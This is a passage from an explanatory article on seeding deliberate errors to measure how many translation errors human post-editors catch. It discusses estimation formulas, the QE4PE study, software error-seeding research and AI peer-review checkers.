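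Ranking a whole team makes the problem worse, because someone always comes first and someone last. If all 24 QE4PE editors had been equally thorough, their scores would typically still have ranged from about 4 to about 10 by chance.

People are also inconsistent. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat their work after two months, an annotator marked an overlapping error both times in only about 30% of cases. Many of those errors were minor, and people may mark critical errors more consistently, but a single test still measures a reviewer on only one occasion.

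The tester would need about 96 errors, or seven to eight tests of this size, to estimate one person's long-run detection rate to within 10 percentage points. After a single test, reviewing the individual misses in the debriefing can be more useful than the score.

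## Whether seeded errors are caught as often as real ones

Organizations that plant errors to test their reviewers usually care more about the errors the machine translation system made itself (native errors). The correction rate for seeded errors can be used to estimate how many native errors remain in the text, but only if both kinds are equally easy to catch. There is little evidence that they are, so reviewers who correct 46% of the seeded errors may correct a higher or lower share of the native ones.

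### From errors found to errors left behind

Suppose a text contains *S* seeded errors and an unknown number *N* of native critical errors, and a reviewer has the same probability *p* of catching any of them. On average, the reviewer will find *pS* seeded errors and *pN* native ones. The tester counts the seeded errors found, *s*, and the native errors found, *n*. Since *s*/*S* is an estimate of *p*, dividing *n* by it gives an estimate of *N*:

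*N* = *n* / (*s*/*S*) = *nS*/*s*

If the reviewer finds 6 of 13 seeded errors and 9 native critical errors, the estimated total is 9 × 13 / 6 = 19.5 native critical errors. The reviewer has corrected 9 of them, so about 10 remain.

If the reviewer is instead *k* times as likely to catch a native error as a seeded one, the estimate becomes *nS*/(*ks*). The table shows the result for the same review.

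| *k* | Native errors caught | Estimated native errors | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 39 | 30 |
| 1 | 46% | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 13 | 4 |
| 2 | 92% | 9.75 | 0.75 |

The reviewer's results are identical in every row, so they can't show whether the text still contains one critical error or 30.

Even if *k* is exactly 1, small numbers of errors make the estimate uncertain. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force on the method that Mills had proposed for software, points out that the estimate moves in jumps because the reviewer can only find a whole number of seeded errors. In the example, finding one more seeded error would lower the estimate from 19.5 native errors to 16.7, and finding one fewer would raise it to 23.4. The 95% Wilson interval for finding 6 of 13 seeded errors is 23% to 71%, which corresponds to 13 to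 39 native errors.

The formula also fails if the reviewer finds no seeded errors, because it then divides by zero. The 1977 report gives a modified version that avoids this by adding 1 to each count. In the example, the reviewer found 15 errors in total, seeded and native, so the modified estimate of all the errors in the text is 16 × 14 / 7 − 1 = 31. Subtracting the 13 seeded errors leaves 18 native ones.

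The count of native errors found should exclude false alarms. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-5-based checker to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper, and human experts confirmed 83% of the flags they examined. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted in copies of their own papers. The formula would give an estimate of about 6.5 real mistakes per paper (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60). Bianchi and colleagues don't apply this correction and only call their count a conservative estimate, which is sensible because nobody knows whether the planted mistakes were as hard to find as the real ones.

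### A rough comparison from QE4PE

QE4PE allows a rough comparison of seeded and real errors in translation. Graders marked errors in a sample of the segments before and after editing. The table compares the share of seeded errors that each group caught with the fall in major accuracy errors (mostly mistranslations). It adds up the Italian and Dutch counts that Sarti and colleagues published.

| Editors | Seeded errors caught | Major accuracy errors, before and after | Fall |
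|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 44% | 58 to 32 | 45% |
| Oracle highlights | 63% | 58 to 32 | 45% |
| Unsupervised highlights | 60% | 58 to 44 | 24% |
| Supervised highlights | 60% | 58 to 42 | 28% |

For editors without highlights, the two rates almost match, as the formula assumes. For the other three groups, the seeded errors make the editing look much better than the graders' counts do. An organization that relied on the 60% for editors with unsupervised highlights might badly underestimate how many errors remained. Those highlights may have responded to the manual changes in the text, but that would not explain the gap in the other two groups.

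The comparison has several weaknesses. The fall is a net figure, so each error an editor introduced cancels out one that was corrected. In Italian, the texts edited with unsupervised highlights had 30 major accuracy errors, up from 26 before editing. Missed errors can't explain an increase, so either the editors added errors or the graders were inconsistent. The graders' sample probably also included some of the seeded errors, so the two columns partly overlap. Finally, the graders could count only the native errors they noticed.

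### Comparisons in software

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct comparison of seeded and natural errors, in software. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written. Human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, were less likely to identify all the serious problems in this code than in code with ChatGPT's own bugs. The inserted bugs were more severe on average.

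This suggests that seeded errors are harder to catch, but the way the researchers selected both sets of bugs favors that result. They asked the programmers to check that an AI reviewer missed each inserted bug at least once in three attempts. The natural bugs came from code in which an earlier human reviewer had already pointed out a clear problem, which excluded bugs that nobody had noticed. Translation has the same problem, because any list of real errors contains only those that somebody found.

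In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) studied how well test cases, rather than human reviewers, detect software faults. A test case runs a program on chosen inputs to see whether it fails. On average, a test case exposed 14% of the real faults in a program from the European Space Agency, but 3.5% of the faults that engineers had inserted by hand into seven other programs. The people who built that second set had discarded about 38% of the original faults as too easy to detect and 18% as too hard. When Andrews and colleagues made simple automatic changes to the space program, such as deleting a statement, sets of 100 test cases detected about 75% of the changes, compared with 77% of the real faults.

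Translation testers apply a similar filter when they discard every seeded error that a native speaker notices without the source. The remaining seeded errors are probably harder to catch than the machine's own, in which case the formula would overestimate how many errors the machine made.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested whether seeded errors in software are as hard to find as native ones. The researchers took 17 programs written independently for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one seeded error. Seeded and native errors were about equally hard to find, judged by how long a program ran before failing. But errors of the same kind differed greatly in difficulty, so a small set of seeded errors could easily be harder or easier to find than the native ones by chance. A seeded error also occasionally corrected a native one.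 The same could happen in a translation if the machine had replaced an adjective with its opposite and a tester reversed it again.

### Planted and real mistakes in peer review

The widest gap in the other direction, with seeded errors caught more often than real ones, comes from AI reviewers. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to create 1,164 altered copies of AI conference papers, each with one planted contradiction, and gave them to automated peer-review systems. The best system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claim. On papers withdrawn because of real mistakes, the best system found 26% of the mistakes, or 16% under a stricter scoring rule.

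Awkward wording may have made the planted contradictions easier to spot. Human raters checked 50 of them and judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighboring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

The gap may have other causes. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, whereas the systems were designed for machine-learning papers. Some of the authors' retraction notes were also so vague that a valid criticism might not have matched them. Teo and colleagues report that all four systems did worse on real mistakes, but this is less clear for the weaker ones. The second-best system caught roughly 18% of the main-claim contradictions, about a quarter as many as the best system, and one of the weaker systems also scored 18% on the withdrawn papers under the looser rule.

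This illustrates a risk for translation tests, since a post-editor may also pause at a sentence that doesn't follow from the one before it. It doesn't show how human reviewers would have done.

### Which kind is harder to see

Hand-made errors can be too easy to catch because the person inserting them usually changes a word or two and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. A translation system produces the whole sentence, so its mistakes tend to fit the surrounding grammar and style. *Quality Estimation without Human-labeled Data* (2021) compared two automatic ways of making faulty translations. One had a language model replace words in an existing translation, and the other used the output of an ordinary translation system. Bilingual volunteers found that the translation system's errors were subtler and that its omissions left the sentence fluent, while the replaced words often caused more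 drastic errors. Something similar may apply to AI-written code. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) found that such code can look correct at first glance and mislead its users.

Other hand-made errors are probably too hard, such as the corrupted acronyms in QE4PE, which editors without highlights almost never caught. If the machine's own errors included no corrupted acronyms, seeding them would make the reviewers look less effective than they were. Suppose a reviewer finds nine of the machine's own errors. At those editors' overall detection rate of 44%, the formula estimates about 21 in total, so 12 would remain. At their 61% rate for errors other than acronyms, it estimates about 15, so six would remain.

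Both problems can occur in the same test, and they may cancel out. This could explain why the two rates were so close for QE4PE's editors without highlights. If so, the rates might not have been as close with a different set of 13 errors.

### When the machine makes fewer errors

QE4PE used an open translation model that made many mistakes. Better systems make fewer, and their mistakes may be harder to catch. In *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024), professionals post-edited English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 competition. Their edits reduced the number of segments with a major error by 41% for a middle-ranked system, but by only 4% for the best one, which was based on GPT-4.

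The 4% could mean that the remaining errors were very hard to see, or that the editors introduced nearly as many as they removed. Seeding the same errors in both translations would help to separate these explanations. If editors caught the seeded errors equally often in both but removed a smaller share of the better system's own errors, those errors would probably be harder to see.

Liu and colleagues also found that editors changed 68% of the segments from the best system but only 35% of those from a human translator, although graders had rated the human translation slightly worse. They suggest that the unfamiliar patterns of machine translation make its errors stand out. If so, reviewers may miss more errors as machine translation becomes more like human writing, and a detection rate measured on an older system's output would then overstate how many errors they catch.

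Native errors can also become too rare for the formula to be very useful. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, audited 50 AI-drafted discharge notes and found six omissions and one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that note (83%) removed the fabrication, but a single case is weak evidence of how well they would catch other fabrications.

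If a reviewer catches 6 of 13 seeded errors but no native ones, the formula gives an estimate of zero native errors in the text. But if the text had four native errors, a reviewer with a 46% chance of catching each one would miss all four 8% of the time. For a very good translation system, the tester may have to combine results from many documents to get a meaningful estimate.

### Reusing errors that real systems made

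Testers can make seeded errors more realistic by taking them from real machine translations. They run several current systems on the source text, have translators look for critical errors in the output, and replace a correct sentence with a faulty one that a system produced. Using the whole sentence preserves the wording that makes the error fluent.

The translators who collect these errors will miss some, and the ones they miss are likely to be the hardest to spot. Giving several people plenty of time would reduce this bias but not remove it. A borrowed sentence may also use different terminology from the rest of the document, so the tester has to check that it fits. The collection will need regular updating too, because a new system may make different errors from an old one.

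Testers can check whether seeded errors stand out by showing translators a mix of seeded and native errors and asking them to guess which are which. If they guess no better than chance, the seeded errors don't look artificial. McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test by training AI models to recognize code that someone had altered, and found that small models did poorly. One kind of error could still be easier to catch than the other, because translators in this test are shown where the errors are and don't have to find them.

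### Matching by type and visibility

Another approach is to compare seeded errors only with native errors that are about as obvious. Translators could rate how obvious each error is without knowing whether it is seeded or native. Their scale could be modeled on the one Chopra and colleagues gave GPT-4o, although human ratings would be better than GPT-4o's for a test of people. The tester then applies the formula separately to the obvious and the subtle errors and adds the results.

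Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example caught five of six obvious seeded errors but only one of seven subtle ones, and that eight of the nine native errors found were obvious. The estimate is

8 × 6/5 + 1 × 7/1 = 16.6 native errors,

compared with 19.5 without the split. But if two of the nine had been subtle instead of one, the estimate would be 22.4. Splitting a small test into groups removes one source of error and adds another, because each group depends on so few catches.

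Matching by type may also miss many real errors because the list of types is incomplete. Rei, Felice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* that the error types in an earlier method for creating artificial grammar mistakes covered only 36% of the errors in a collection of learners' writing. Even a complete list would not make errors of the same type equally easy to catch, as the two number errors in QE4PE showed.

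### Having a second reviewer count the misses

A second reviewer can look for native errors that the first one missed, and there are usually many. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review the errors that another translator had marked in a machine translation. The reviewers deleted 21–25% of the marks and added new ones equal to 55–59% of the original number. If all these changes were right, the first translator had found at most 56–59% of the errors.

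The second reviewer should not see the first one's marks, because reviewers may leave false marks in place. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in one document per language pair, and the translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. One translator left 79% unchanged.

If two people review the original translation independently, the tester can estimate the number of native errors without seeding any. Suppose one finds 9, the other finds 12, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 9 errors, or two-thirds, so the 12 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 18. The 1977 report also describes this method, and warns that it underestimates the total if some errors are hard for everyone to find, because neither reviewer will find them.

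Seeded errors can also help to check the second reviewer. In the original example, the first reviewer left seven of the 13 seeded errors in the text, and the formula estimated that about 10 native errors also remained. If the second reviewer then finds five of those seven seeded errors and seven native ones, the new estimate of the native errors left after the first review is 7 × 7/5 = 9.8, which agrees with the earlier estimate.

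Now suppose that native errors are only half as likely to be caught as seeded ones, so 30 remain. A second reviewer who finds five of the seven seeded errors would catch about 36% of the native ones, or 11. That is more than the formula's estimate of how many were left, so the tester would know the first estimate was too low.

This check requires another full comparison of the translation with its source, ideally by someone with more time or subject knowledge than the first reviewer. It can't reveal errors that neither person can recognize, such as a wrong enzyme name that both take for the correct term.
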